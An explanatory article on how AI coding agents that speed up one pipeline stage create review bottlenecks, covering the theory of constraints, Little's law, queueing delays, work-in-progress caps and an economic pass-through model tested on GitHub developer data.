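# AI agents that optimize a local workflow metric while creating bottlenecks elsewhere

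## Stages, bottlenecks and two ways of measuring a pipeline

A pipeline is a series of steps in which each step works on the output of the one before it. Software teams, factories and many laboratories work this way. When an AI agent takes over one step, its operators tend to judge it by a measure of that step alone, such as the number of code changes it writes. That measure can rise steeply while the whole pipeline delivers little more than before, delivers later, or delivers less. Most of the theory that explains this comes from the study of factories and predates AI agents.

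A hypothetical software team can write 8 changes a day, review 10 and release 12. It releases only 8 a day because writing is the slowest stage. The team then brings in a coding agent, which doubles writing to 16 changes a day, but the reviewers can still handle only 10. Releases rise to 10 a day, and the backlog of unreviewed changes grows by 6 a day, reaching 60 after ten working days.

| Changes written per day | Changes released per day | Daily growth of the unreviewed pile |
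|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 12 | 10 | 2 |
| 16 | 10 | 6 |

Writing was the bottleneck at first, so raising it from 8 to 10 changes a day gave the team a quarter more finished software. Beyond 10, review becomes the bottleneck, and extra writing adds nothing to releases unless review speeds up too. A manager who tried the agent at 9 changes a day would have seen every extra change reach users, and might reasonably have expected the same at 16.

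### The terms

Writing, review and release are each a *stage*: one step of a pipeline, with its own workers or machines. Writing is *upstream* of review, meaning earlier in the pipeline, and release is *downstream* of it. A stage's *capacity* is the most items it can process per unit of time. The *bottleneck* is the stage whose capacity limits what the whole pipeline can finish. In a simple line, where every item passes once through every stage, that is the stage with the lowest capacity:

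finished changes per day = min(writing, review, release)

Before the agent arrived this was min(8, 10, 12) = 8. Afterwards it was min(16, 10, 12) = 10.

*Utilization* is the rate at which work arrives at a stage divided by the stage's capacity. Before the agent, the utilization of review was 8/10, or 80 percent. Afterwards it was 160 percent, and the work that exceeded the reviewers' capacity had to wait.

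The two ways of measuring the team now give different results. A *local metric* describes one stage's own performance. For writing, it might be the number of pull requests opened, a pull request being a proposed code change submitted for review before it joins the project. *End-to-end throughput* is the number of finished, accepted items that leave the whole pipeline per unit of time. In the example, the local metric rose by 100 percent and end-to-end throughput by 25 percent, so the *pass-through*, the share of the stage's gain that reached the end of the pipeline, was a quarter. Both measurements are accurate, but it is a mistake to treat the local metric as a measure of end-to-end throughput.

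*Work in progress* is everything that has entered the pipeline and not yet left it. *Cycle time* is how long an item takes to get through the pipeline, including time spent waiting. If an engineer writes a change in an hour and it then waits six days for a reviewer, its cycle time is more than six days.

An *AI agent* here is a system in which a trained model chooses actions and carries them out over many steps without a person approving each one. Coding agents, which write, test and submit changes, are a familiar example. Others include the planner of a self-driving laboratory, which picks the next experiments for machines to run, and learned controllers, which developers train to run one piece of equipment or to route jobs between several. The arithmetic above would be the same if the team had hired eight more programmers, but adding agents is easier. Osmani (2026), in *The Orchestration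 Tax is You*, writes that starting another coding agent takes only a keystroke or a one-sentence prompt, while checking its work still takes a person's attention, and that person can't be duplicated.

### The theory of constraints

The best-known account of bottlenecks is the theory of constraints, which Eliyahu Goldratt developed while running a company that sold scheduling software to factories. Goldratt and Cox, in *The Goal*, a novel first published in 1984, present it through a failing plant whose manager learns from an adviser named Jonah that the plant can produce no more than its bottlenecks do. Jonah's rule is that "an hour lost at a bottleneck is an hour lost for the entire system". The plant's accountants had put the cost of running one bottleneck machine at $32.50 an hour. Jonah divides the whole plant's monthly expenses, $1.6 million, by the 585 hours the machine is available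 and gets $2,735. (The accountant later trims this to $2,188, because only 80 percent of the products pass through a bottleneck.)

The companion rule, for every stage other than the bottleneck (BN), is that "an hour saved at a non-BN is a mirage". Trietsch (2004) quotes it in *From the Flawed “Theory of Constraints” to Hierarchically Balancing Criticalities (HBC)* from the principles behind Goldratt's software. Once the agent has pushed writing past 10 changes a day, halving the time it takes to write each change saves many hours but produces no additional releases.

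Local accounting can also undervalue an improvement at the bottleneck. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare describe a line of three departments with capacities of 100, 75 and 110 units a week. The middle department could spend $100,000 to make 25 more units a week and save $20,000 a year in labor. Its manager counts only the labor savings, so the investment appears to take five years to pay back. But at a profit of $100 a unit, the extra output is worth $130,000 a year to the business, and the investment pays back in eight or nine months.

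Goldratt did not set out a procedure in the novel's first edition. As Goldratt (1996), in *My Saga to Improve Production*, recalls, readers agreed with the book, called it common sense and then carried on as before, partly because it offered them examples and no method. The five focusing steps, which Goldratt added to the second edition, were the remedy. Applied to the software team after the agent's arrival, they run as follows:

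1. Identify the bottleneck. It is review.
2. Exploit it, which means wasting none of its time. The novel's plant moves quality inspection ahead of its bottlenecks, so that they never work on a part that is already defective. The team could likewise run automated tests before a change reaches a reviewer.
3. Subordinate everything else to that decision. The agent writes about 10 changes a day, because that is what the reviewers can take.
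4. Elevate the bottleneck, by adding capacity to it. More reviewers might bring review to 14 a day.
5. If the bottleneck has moved, return to the first step. With review at 14, releases stop at 12, and release is the new limit.

Subordination is the hard step for anyone who answers for a local metric, because it means deliberately leaving a fast stage idle. Goldratt (2006), in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, traces the idea to Henry Ford, who limited the floor space for unfinished work between neighboring work centers. When the space was full, the workers feeding it had to stop. Taiichi Ohno of Toyota later achieved the same with cards. Each card authorized one container of parts, and workers could not produce without one. Goldratt concludes that a production line needs a way to tell people when not to produce, and that managers must stop measuring each work center by how busy it is.

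Writers on AI coding have applied the theory but disagree about where the bottleneck will move. Osmani, writing in 2026, thinks it will be the human reviewer, so the right number of parallel agents is the number whose work that person can properly review, which for most people is in the low single digits. Nygard, also writing in 2026, expects the bottleneck to settle in the systems that store, build, test and deploy code. Both are practitioners arguing from experience, without measurements. The answer may well differ between a small team with fast tests and a large team with slow ones.

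Trietsch, a sharp critic of the theory, grants that it often succeeds in practice but argues that its rules about hours lost and saved hold only if capacities never vary and jobs never compete for the same resource. Trietsch thinks these conditions are never met. Suppose that reviewers can handle 10 changes a day, that writing averages 10 but varies between 6 and 14, and that no changes are waiting. On a day when 6 arrive, the reviewers lose four reviews that they cannot get back. Faster writing would have prevented some of that loss, so an hour saved upstream of the bottleneck would have been worth something. The objection matters when two stages have similar capacities, but much less when an agent writes 16 changes a day for the same reviewers.

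However, stages often have similar capacities, and the focusing steps make this more likely. Each round of step 4 raises the capacity of the weakest stage toward that of the next weakest, so, as Trietsch points out, a team that follows the steps ends up with several stages that could each be the limit. If review and release can both handle 12 changes a day, the bottleneck might be review on Monday because a reviewer is absent, then release on Tuesday because a deployment fails. Readers told Goldratt that their bottlenecks were constantly moving, and he accepted that this was true.

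The limit may also lie outside the pipeline. *Theory of constraints* (Blackstone, 2001) reports Goldratt's definition of a constraint as "anything that limits the performance of a system", which covers much more than machines and staff. Goldratt describes plants that improved until production no longer limited the company. Further improvements in production created surplus workers without raising throughput, and in the next downturn managers cut the departments that had improved most. A software team can have the same problem if it releases 12 changes a day to customers who have use for only 5.

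### Little's law

Work in progress and cycle time are tied together by a simple equation, Little's law. In the form that operations managers use, it reads:

work in progress = throughput × cycle time

If the team has 40 open changes and finishes 10 a day, the average change takes 40/10 = 4 days from start to finish, which the team can calculate without timing individual changes.

The law can be derived by counting the open changes each day over a long period of T days. The counts add up to a total, D, measured in change-days, so average work in progress is D/T. If N changes passed through in that period, throughput was N/T and each change spent an average of D/N days in the pipeline. Multiplying the two gives D/T, so average work in progress equals throughput times average time in the pipeline. *Little's Law* (Little and Graves, 2008) stresses that the result needs no assumption about how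 many reviewers there are, the order in which they take the work or how long each review lasts.

Little's law requires a pipeline in rough balance. For a pipeline that never empties, Little and Graves require that the amount of work in progress be about the same at the start and end of the period, and that its average age neither rise nor fall. The team with 16 changes coming in and 10 going out fails the first condition, so dividing its open changes by its throughput does not give the average cycle time over the period. The calculation with 40 open changes is for a team that has limited itself to writing 10 changes a day.

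The condition about age is easier to overlook. Little and Graves imagine a shop that always stocks 100 dolls and sells two a week, which suggests that a doll stays for 50 weeks. But customers dislike dolls with mauve hats, so those accumulate and age on the shelf while the rest sell in less than 50 weeks. Similarly, if reviewers keep picking the short, easy changes, the number of open changes in a review queue may hold steady for months while the difficult ones go stale.

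### No further gain, longer delay, and less finished work

People who say that an agent has "created a bottleneck" may mean any of three outcomes, and the three call for different evidence.

The mildest outcome is that the agent's extra speed brings no further gain. Suppose the team allows at most 40 open changes and the agent stops whenever the limit is reached. The team releases 10 changes a day, and each takes four days. Part of the agent's capacity goes unused, and the team may be paying for it, but users are better off than they were at 8 changes a day.

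Remove the limit and delay sets in. The team still releases 10 changes a day, so a chart of throughput looks exactly as it did. But the unreviewed pile grows by 6 a day, and after 20 working days it holds 120 changes. If the reviewers work in order of arrival, a change submitted that evening waits 12 working days before anyone opens it. Nygard notes that such a pile carries a cost of its own and that each new item has to wait behind it. An urgent fix suffers along with everything else, unless someone moves it to the front. (Random variation lengthens waits well before a stage reaches its full capacity, for reasons that belong with the mathematics of queues.)

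A pile of changes waiting for review reduces the team's output only if the extra work uses up capacity at the bottleneck or turns another stage into a tighter bottleneck. Suppose the reviewers now spend part of each day sorting the pile and rereading changes that have gone out of date, and their capacity falls from 10 to 7. The team then releases fewer changes than the 8 it released before it had an agent. If their capacity falls only to 9, the team releases fewer changes than it did when the agent was helping most, but still more than the original 8. Anyone who claims that an agent reduced output therefore has to say which period they are comparing with.

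*The Goal* contains two examples of this kind. The plant is fictional, so they illustrate the mechanism but are not evidence of how common it is. In the first, the plant replaces three types of older machine with a single new one, which cuts the working time per part from 14 minutes to 10 but makes only 6 parts an hour. The plant had owned two, five and three of the old machines, which on the novel's figures could together make 37.5 parts an hour with every machine staffed.

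The second example more closely resembles an agent that produces too much. Goldratt and Cox have the plant release raw material whenever workers run short of things to do, and the excess reaches a group of milling machines that had never been a bottleneck. Parts bound for the bottlenecks get priority there and come to take up 75 to 80 percent of the machines' time. Other parts, which final assembly needs just as much, wait two or three weeks, and the plant cannot complete its orders. The manager first thinks of rushing the missing parts through. Jonah warns that the plant would then have to do so all the time, and advises releasing material for the bottlenecks only at the rate they need it. The plant does this, and the shortages end within weeks.

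## Why work piles up when one stage speeds up

Changes start to queue for review well before the agent writes more than the reviewers can handle. Reviewers who can do 10 changes a day and receive 8 have a fifth of their time to spare, but the changes don't arrive evenly. If three arrive together, two have to wait, and the reviewers can't use a quiet afternoon to get ahead on changes that haven't been written yet. As the agent writes more changes, the reviewers have less free time to catch up after a busy spell.

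### Waiting at a single stage

The simplest model of a queue has one server, who takes items in order of arrival. Items arrive at random, each independently of the others. Service times are random too. Most are short, a few are long, and a job that has already taken an hour is on average no nearer its end than one that has just begun. If the server can handle C items a day and A items arrive, with A below C, then

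average time in the stage = 1 / (C − A)

The time includes both waiting and service. The formula comes from treating the reviewers as one person who does 10 changes a day. When a new change arrives, an average of L others are already in the stage. The reviewer needs 1/C of a day for each of them and another 1/C for the new one, so the average time in the stage, T, is (L + 1)/C. By Little's law, L = A × T, so T = (A × T + 1)/C, and solving for T gives 1/(C − A).

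| Changes arriving per day | Utilization of review | Average days in review | Average number of changes in review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 | 19 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 | 99 |
| 12 | 120% | no average; rises without end | grows by 2 a day |

When arrivals rise from 8 to 9.5 changes a day, the team finishes 19 percent more changes, but each one spends four times as long in review. These are long-run averages. Near full capacity, the queue takes weeks or months to reach them, so a short trial at 9.5 changes a day would understate the eventual delay. At 12 a day, the queue keeps growing, so there is no long-run average.

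Review times at real companies have risen by amounts that such a queue could produce. *What Will Replace Pull Requests* (2026) cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a vendor of developer analytics. The median time in review rose by 441.5 percent between each organization's periods of lowest and highest AI adoption. An increase from 8 to about 9.6 arrivals a day would have the same effect in the simple queue. The comparison doesn't prove that queues caused the rise, though, because changes written with AI may also be larger or harder to check.

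### Irregular arrivals and irregular reviews

The simple formula assumes one particular kind of randomness. In 1961 the mathematician John Kingman published an approximation that covers many others. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply it to people who check AI output:

average wait ≈ [u / (1 − u)] × [(Va + Vs) / 2] × S

The result is the wait before a review starts. Utilization is u, and the congestion term u/(1 − u) is 4 at 80 percent utilization, 9 at 90 percent and 19 at 95 percent. Va measures how irregular the arrivals are. It is the variance of the times between arrivals divided by the square of their average, so it is 0 for evenly spaced arrivals and 1 for the random arrivals of the simple queue. Vs is the same measure for review times, and S is the average review time. Bartolucci and Vivo note that the approximation becomes exact as utilization approaches 100 percent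 and is reasonably accurate at moderate levels.

For reviewers who receive 8 changes a day and take 0.1 day to review each, the congestion term is 4. If Va and Vs are both 1, the average wait is 4 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.4 days. Adding the 0.1 day for the review itself gives the half day in the table. If the agent still submits 8 changes a day but in bursts, so that Va is 4, the average wait rises to 4 × 2.5 × 0.1 = 1.0 day, even though the reviewers still have a fifth of their time free.

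An agent that submits its work in batches can easily produce this much irregularity. If batches arrive at random times and their sizes follow a geometric distribution with an average of 2.5 changes, Va reaches 4. An exact calculation for that case gives a wait of 1.15 days, so the approximation is slightly low. Unpredictable batches do more harm than regular ones. If an agent delivered exactly eight changes every morning and reviewers took 0.1 day over each, they would clear each batch before the next one came, and the average wait would be only 0.35 days. Long waits occur when a batch arrives before reviewers have finished the previous one. An operator whose agent holds back finished changes and submits them together can therefore shorten the queue by having it submit each change when it is ready.

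Irregular review times lengthen the queue just as irregular arrivals do, and AI can make reviews more irregular while making them shorter on average. Bartolucci and Vivo illustrate this with numbers they chose rather than measured in a workplace. Doing a task by hand takes one hour on average, with little variation (Vs is 0.10). With an AI draft, a person spends only half an hour checking, but in 15 percent of cases an error gets through and adds, on average, more than two hours of work for the same team. The average time per task falls to 0.85 hours, while Vs rises to 1.25. If a new task arrives every two hours, the average wait is about 0.55 hours by hand and 0.71 hours with AI. The queue is shorter with AI only when tasks arrive faster than about 0.76 an hour, because the manual team is then busy enough for the saving in average time to outweigh the irregularity.

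### Why speed alone cannot lower output

Speeding up one stage of a simple pipeline can make changes wait longer at later stages, but it cannot reduce the number that get finished. This assumes that each change passes through each stage once, and that each stage has its own workers, who take changes in order of arrival and never sit idle while work is waiting. It also assumes that changes stay in the queue and remain usable until someone reaches them, and that the length of the queue does not affect how long each change takes to review.

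Under these assumptions the reviewers can start on a change as soon as its author has finished it and they themselves have finished the change before it. So for the change in position n:

review of n finishes = the later of (writing of n finishes, review of n − 1 finishes) + review time of n

If writing speeds up, change n is ready for review sooner, and the review of the previous change finishes no later than before. The review of change n therefore can't finish later either. The same reasoning applies to each later change and then to the release stage, so by any given date the team has released at least as many changes as it would have with the slower writer.

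Suppose writing takes three hours per change and review takes two. The first three changes finish review at hours 5, 8 and 11, and none waits for a reviewer. If an agent cuts writing to one hour, they finish at hours 3, 5 and 7. The second change now waits an hour for review and the third waits two, but all three finish earlier than before.

*Heavy-tail asymptotics for the length of a busy period* (Foss, Miyazawa and Yuan, 2025) states the result for a much wider class of networks, in which items may take different routes and return to a stage they have already visited. In these networks, shortening any service time never makes any service start or finish later.

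The result applies to positions in the queue, so a particular piece of work can still be delayed. An urgent fix that would have been 50th in line may be 90th once the agent has added its changes, and the 90th change may well finish later than the 50th would have. The result also counts every change equally. If most of the agent's changes are trivial, the team could release as many changes as before but fewer of the ones people want.

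When an agent's speed does reduce the number of finished items, at least one of the assumptions must have failed. There are four main ways for that to happen:

- Rework increases. Each change that comes back takes up reviewing time without adding a release. A constant rate of return isn't enough to lower output, because the result that Foss and colleagues state already allows for it. The faster stage has to send on work that comes back more often than before.
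- The checkers slow down under load. Besides sorting the pile, they may have to switch between changes or answer authors who want to know what is happening, so each review takes longer. They may also respond by checking less, which keeps reviews short but lets more errors through.
- Stages share people or equipment. If the engineers who review also write the agent's instructions, and each instruction uses a fiftieth of a day's reviewing time, then 16 instructions use up 32 percent of it. That leaves time for 6.8 reviews a day, fewer than the 8 releases the team managed without an agent.
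- Work expires or conflicts while it waits. Someone then has to redo it or throw it away, often after a reviewer has already spent time on it.

Sharing also makes pipelines harder to analyze. In a network with only one type of job, queues stay stable as long as every station can handle more work than it receives. *A Numerical Approach to Stability of Multi-class Queueing Networks* (Leahu, Mandjes and Oprescu, 2016) points out that this condition is not sufficient when jobs with different routes or service needs use the same server. No general formula replaces it, so the paper uses simulation to determine how much work such a network can take. An operator who compares capacities stage by stage, as in the example of the software team, could conclude that a shared laboratory robot has time to spare and still see its queue grow without limit.

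When work can expire while it waits, a growing queue can stop output entirely. Suppose that a change goes out of date after waiting five days, because other people have altered the code around it, and that reviewers discover this only by doing the review. The agent submits 16 changes a day, and the reviewers handle 10, in order of arrival. Each day's submissions wait about 0.6 days longer than the previous day's. From about the fourteenth day, every change the reviewers open is out of date, so the team releases nothing even though the reviewers are working as hard as before. If they took the newest changes first, they could complete 10 a day and let the others expire. Real changes seldom go out of date this abruptly, and an agent may be able to update a stale one with little effort, but the example shows that the order in which reviewers take changes can matter as much as the number they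 review.

Conflicts between waiting changes become more likely as the pile grows. Twelve open changes form 66 pairs that might conflict, and 120 form 7,140. In the data from *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026), 79.4 percent of 33,596 agent-written pull requests were open at the same time as another agent-written one. These overlaps occurred in 40.2 percent of the 2,807 repositories, so they were concentrated in the busier projects. Overlapping pull requests do not necessarily conflict.

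Working through a queue of interacting changes is also difficult for AI. *BulkPR-Bench* (2026) tests models on queues from 18 software repositories. The three best models scored 66.6, 62.0 and 57.9 percent, against 53.1 percent for the strongest baseline that took the changes in sequence. Handing the backlog to another agent may therefore help, but only 8 of 324 runs completed a queue exactly.

### What a cap on work in progress does

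Under a cap on work in progress, once a fixed number of items are in the pipeline, nobody starts another until one leaves. *To Pull or Not to Pull* (Hopp and Spearman, 2004) argues that this rule accounts for most of the benefit manufacturers get from "pull" production, the family of methods that includes Toyota's kanban cards. The paper defines a pull system as one that explicitly limits work in progress.

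How much output a given cap allows depends on how irregular the work is. Hopp and Spearman's "practical worst case" is a benchmark for a line whose stages all have the same capacity and whose service times are as random as those in the simple queue. Gallego, in *Throughput, Work-in-Process, and Cycle Time*, a set of course notes, gives a short justification. An item that arrives at a stage can expect to find the other items spread evenly over the line. With three stages that each handle 10 items a day and a cap of w items, it finds (w − 1)/3 ahead of it at each stage, and each of those takes 0.1 day. Over the three stages the waits add up to (w − 1)/10 days, and the item's own processing takes 0.3 days:

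cycle time = 0.3 + (w − 1)/10

Little's law then gives the throughput:

throughput = w / cycle time = 10 × w / (w + 2)

| Items allowed in the line | Finished items per day | Cycle time in days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.0 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 0.8 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 9.4 | 3.2 |
| 60 | 9.7 | 6.2 |

Raising the cap from 12 to 30 adds 9 percent to output and more than doubles the cycle time. Raising it to 60 adds another 3 percent and nearly doubles the cycle time again. Hopp and Spearman say that adding work to an already saturated line is pointless.

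The software team with an agent does better than this benchmark because its stages have unequal capacities of 16, 10 and 12 changes a day. With equally random service times and a cap of 12 open changes, it would release about 9.7 changes a day, each taking about 1.2 days. The agent has spare capacity, so it quickly replaces each change that leaves the line, and the reviewers seldom run out of work.

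A team could get the same result by controlling the rate at which it starts work, but it would need to know the capacity of the line, which depends on absences, rework and how hard the changes are. If a manager sets the rate at 10 changes a day and the reviewers can do only 9, the pile grows by one change a day until somebody notices. A cap that is slightly wrong reduces output slightly or adds a little delay, and anyone can check it by counting open changes. Hopp and Spearman consider this robustness a fundamental advantage of a cap.

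A capped line also needs less work in progress for the same output, although Hopp and Spearman call that effect relatively minor. If a line of three equal stages finishes 8.6 items a day, it holds about 18 items on average without a cap and 12 with one.

In a simple pipeline, capping work in progress cannot increase output because, as Foss and colleagues observe, delaying the start of one service delays later ones too. A cap can increase output when work goes stale, when reviewers slow down under pressure, or when an excess of one kind of work ties up shared machines, because a longer queue wastes capacity in these cases. A shorter queue also helps reviewers catch repeated mistakes sooner. If the agent makes the same error in every change, reviewers with a queue of 12 will find it after about a day, while reviewers with a queue of 120 will find it after about twelve days, by which time the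 agent has repeated it many times.

The cap doesn't reduce demand. If people ask for 16 changes a day and the team can finish 10, requests pile up in front of the pipeline, and the total time from request to release may be as long as before. But waiting requests are easier to keep than finished changes, because they have no code that could go out of date and the team can still reorder or drop them.

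Hopp and Spearman describe how Moog, a maker of precision servo valves, streamlined the flow through its assembly areas and capped work in progress there. Lead time in assembly fell from 23 days to 6, and customer service, by the company's measure, rose from below 50 percent to above 95 percent. One of the two writers had been working with Moog. Because the company made several changes together, the case can't show how much the cap contributed.

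### Ways of applying a cap

The theory of constraints has its own method for limiting work, called drum-buffer-rope. The drum is the bottleneck, which sets the pace of the line. The buffer is a small stock of work in front of the bottleneck that keeps it supplied when an earlier stage has problems. The rope is a signal from the bottleneck to the start of the line that lets in a new item each time the bottleneck finishes one. The software team might keep five changes waiting for review, about half a day's work, and let the agent begin another whenever the reviewers complete one. The plant in Goldratt and Cox's novel did much the same when it released material only as fast as its bottlenecks needed it. The rope does not limit work that has already passed the bottleneck, so if deployments fail for a week, reviewed changes will still pile up at the release stage.

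Back-pressure works from one stage to the next, like Ford's limits on floor space and Toyota's cards. When a full queue stops the stage before it, that stage's own queue fills too, and the stoppage spreads upstream until it reaches the agent. This works without anyone knowing where the bottleneck is, which helps when the bottleneck keeps moving. But a full queue can also stop a stage that could have done useful work. Hopp and Spearman report that a line with a single cap on its total work in progress, which they call CONWIP, has higher throughput than a line whose stages block one another.

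A throttle that measures only part of the pipeline can also let work pile up. *Stabilization of an overloaded queueing network using measurement-based admission control* (Leskelä, 2006) analyzes a two-stage line that accepts new work according to the length of the later queue only. Speeding up the later stage can then overload the earlier one. Suppose that 10 requests a day reach a team that can write 8 changes and review 9, and that the team accepts a request only while there are three or fewer changes in review. By Leskelä's formula, both queues stay under control. Then an AI reviewer raises review capacity to 15 a day. The review queue is now nearly always short, so the throttle admits about 9.2 requests a day, and the queue for writing grows by about 1.2 a day, although the team releases no fewer changes than before. Basing the throttle on all admitted but unfinished work would prevent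 this.

*What Will Replace Pull Requests* reports that GitHub, the code-hosting service, now lets maintainers limit the number of open pull requests from users who lack permission to change the project directly, or turn pull requests off altogether. GitHub reported that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026. The limit doesn't cover agents run by the project's own members, so a company whose staff all have that permission would need to set its own cap.

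### When a cap starves the bottleneck

If the cap is too low, the bottleneck sometimes runs out of work and the team loses output. Gallego defines a minimum, the critical work in progress, as the bottleneck's rate multiplied by the time an item would take without waiting. For three stages that each handle 10 items a day, an item would take 0.3 days, so the minimum is 10 × 0.3 = 3 items. With a cap of 2, the line can finish at most 2/0.3, or 6.7, items a day, even if every step takes exactly the same time. When work is irregular, the cap has to be well above the minimum. In the practical worst case, a cap of 3 gives only 6 items a day.

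Adding a long step raises the critical level of work in progress, even if the step can handle many changes at once. Suppose the team adds automated tests that take a full day but can run on any number of changes in parallel. The tests are not a bottleneck, but a change now needs 1.3 days without any waiting, which raises the critical level from 3 changes to 13. A cap of 12 changes in progress, which used to be well above the critical level, now limits the team to at most 9.2 changes a day.

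A cap can also become too tight without anyone altering it, if it counts changes that nobody can work on. When 9 of the 12 open changes are waiting for answers from people on leave, only 3 can progress, and output in the practical worst case falls from 8.6 a day to 6. The team could close the stalled changes or count them separately. If reviewers are often idle while the agent is waiting for permission to start, the cap is probably too low.

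## How much of a faster stage's gain reaches the finished product

In the hypothetical software team, review sets a hard limit on releases, but the limits of real stages are usually more flexible. A reviewer can review each change faster if it arrives with thorough tests, and a team with several drafts of the same feature can pick the one that needs the least work. Extra output from one stage then replaces some of the effort at the next, so more of the first stage's gain reaches users.

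*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) models this trade-off and compares the model with GitHub data. It divides software production into six layers of output: lines of code, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. (A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a version of a project packaged for its users.) Each layer combines the output of the layer below with additional effort, such as checking that the changes in a pull request work together. People supply most of that effort, though AI can supply some.

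### The pass-through formula

Suppose that AI multiplies the output of one layer by A while the effort at the next layer stays the same. In the model, the next layer's output then grows by a factor G:

G = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The upstream weight, θ, is roughly the percentage by which the next layer's output rises when upstream output rises by 1 percent. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well upstream output can replace effort at the next layer. As σ approaches 0, upstream output and effort become useful only in fixed proportions, as in a team where every change needs one full review. When σ is above 1, plentiful code can largely make up for scarce reviewing. The exponent ρ is σ rewritten to keep the formula short.

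The formula comes from a standard production function in economics, in which output equals [α × x^ρ + (1 − α) × e^ρ]^(1/ρ), where x is upstream output, e is effort and α is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Multiplying x by A and dividing the new output by the old gives G. The weight θ is the share of the original bracketed sum that came from the upstream term, α × x^ρ.

Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If the upstream weight is one half and an agent triples upstream output, A^ρ is 3^−3, or 0.037, and the bracket is 0.5 × 0.037 + 0.5 = 0.519. Raising that to the power −1/3 gives 1.24, so a 200 percent gain upstream increases the next layer's output by about 24 percent, a pass-through of 24/200, or 12 percent. With unlimited upstream output, A^ρ shrinks to zero, the bracket falls to 0.5, and G is 1.26, so extra code could raise the next layer's output by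 at most 26 percent.

| Rise in upstream output | Rise in the next layer (θ = 0.5) | Rise in the next layer (θ = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5% | 7% |
| 100% | 21% | 43% |
| 200% | 24% | 53% |
| 900% | 26% | 59% |
| Unlimited | 26% | 59% |

A manager who extrapolates from a small trial can therefore overestimate the benefit of a larger gain, even when no stage has a hard limit. If the faster stage has a weight of one half, nearly half of a 10 percent gain reaches the finished product, but only an eighth of a 200 percent gain does.

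Economists call this the weak-link argument. Michael Kremer and Charles Jones developed it for whole economies, where the tasks that have not improved limit total output. The ceiling on the gain is very sensitive to σ, the elasticity of substitution. With a weight of one half, the ceiling is 26 percent at σ = 0.25, 100 percent at 0.5 and 700 percent at 0.75, and it disappears once σ reaches 1.

When A is above 1, the formula can show a reduced gain but never a fall in output (G below 1), because it leaves out queues, rework and reviewers who slow down under load. In practice, unfinished work piles up. LeadDev's *AI isn't making developers more productive* (2026) quotes Josh King, technology chief of the AI firm &above, whose projects went from three or four open pull requests at a time to more than 20.

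The formula also assumes that people do not change how they divide their time, which Demirer and colleagues call a significant simplification. If developers use the hours they save on writing code to do more review, more of the gain reaches the finished product. In an interview with Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer similarly recommends that managers move people and money to the end of the process, where teams merge, release and maintain software.

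### Why it matters where a tool enters

A gain in lines of code has to pass through five more layers before it reaches a release, and each takes a share. Demirer and colleagues find that their data fit best with an upstream weight of 0.75 at every layer, again with σ at 0.25. With these values, the formula can be rearranged into a simple rule:

1 − 1/G³ = 0.75 × (1 − 1/A³)

The quantity on the left loses a quarter of its value at every layer. If a tool could write unlimited code, the quantity would start at 1 and fall to 0.75^5, or 0.24, by the time it reached releases. Its values at the five layers correspond to 59 percent more files, 32 percent more commits, 20 percent more pull requests, 14 percent more projects and 9 percent more releases. Most of the gain is lost at the first step, where unlimited code yields only 59 percent more files.

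Suppose another tool raises the number of pull requests by 50 percent. Only two layers remain between pull requests and releases, so releases rise by 18 percent, about twice the increase that unlimited code could produce. A modest tool near the end of the pipeline can therefore do more for users than a far more powerful one at the start.

Such a tool is hard to build, however, because most of what goes into a pull request comes from the layers below. In the fitted model, a tool that only sped up assembling and checking pull requests could raise their number by at most 10 percent. To reach 50 percent, it would also have to supply more code, files and commits. An autonomous agent does that when it takes a task and returns a complete pull request.

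### What happened to developers on GitHub

To test the model, Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers who adopted one of three kinds of tool. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types. Interactive agents write and edit code while the developer supervises. Autonomous agents work on a task alone until they have a pull request to submit. The researchers dated each adoption from Microsoft's subscription and usage records, or from traces in public code, such as a configuration file for Anthropic's Claude Code. Microsoft owns GitHub and sells its Copilot coding tools, and at least one of the three researchers disclosed a potentially relevant outside relationship.

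This matched event study compares developers before and after they adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not adopted them. The researchers matched each adopter with a developer who had used none of the tools, had opened a pull request at the same time the previous year, and had made a similar number of commits in the preceding 11 weeks. They chose controls from the previous year because many developers who appear not to use AI may use it privately. They measured each person's output relative to that person's own earlier average. The main results cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the initial burst of experimentation has passed.

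Adding up the effects of all three kinds of tool gives an increase of about 180 percent in commits, 50 percent in projects worked on and 30 percent in releases. Interactive agents alone raised lines of code by 741 percent, pull requests by 65 percent and releases by 20 percent.

The table shows the increases at each layer, the predictions of the model fitted to autocomplete, and the results for developers who adopted Docker, a tool that packages software with everything it needs to run. Docker writes no code, so the researchers used it to check how much activity rises when developers adopt any new tool.

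| Layer | Autocomplete | Model for autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | (starting value) | 741% | 658% | 183% |
| Files | 51% | 54% | 187% | 52% | 68% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 109% | 34% | 23% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 65% | 72% | 22% |
| Projects | 14% | 13% | 26% | 14% | 4% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 20% | not estimated | 12% |

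The results for agents fit the argument about where tools enter the workflow. If interactive agents affected only lines of code, the model would predict 20 percent more pull requests, but the actual rise was more than three times that. Autonomous agents increased pull requests more than twice as much as commits, presumably because they open pull requests themselves.

Comparing the headline figures, a 180 percent rise in commits and a 30 percent rise in releases, slightly overstates the loss because only the commit figure includes autonomous agents. The release figure excludes them because they cannot publish a release and the researchers could not isolate their contribution. For autocomplete and interactive agents together, commits rose by about 145 percent and releases by 30 percent, so releases rose roughly a fifth as much as commits.

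Lines of code are also a poor starting point, because AI tends to write more of them for the same job. Demirer and colleagues accept that this may inflate the counts of lines and files, but argue that it does not affect commits, pull requests or releases. The drop from 65 percent more pull requests to 20 percent more releases is therefore better evidence of a bottleneck than the drop from 741 percent more lines of code to the same 20 percent.

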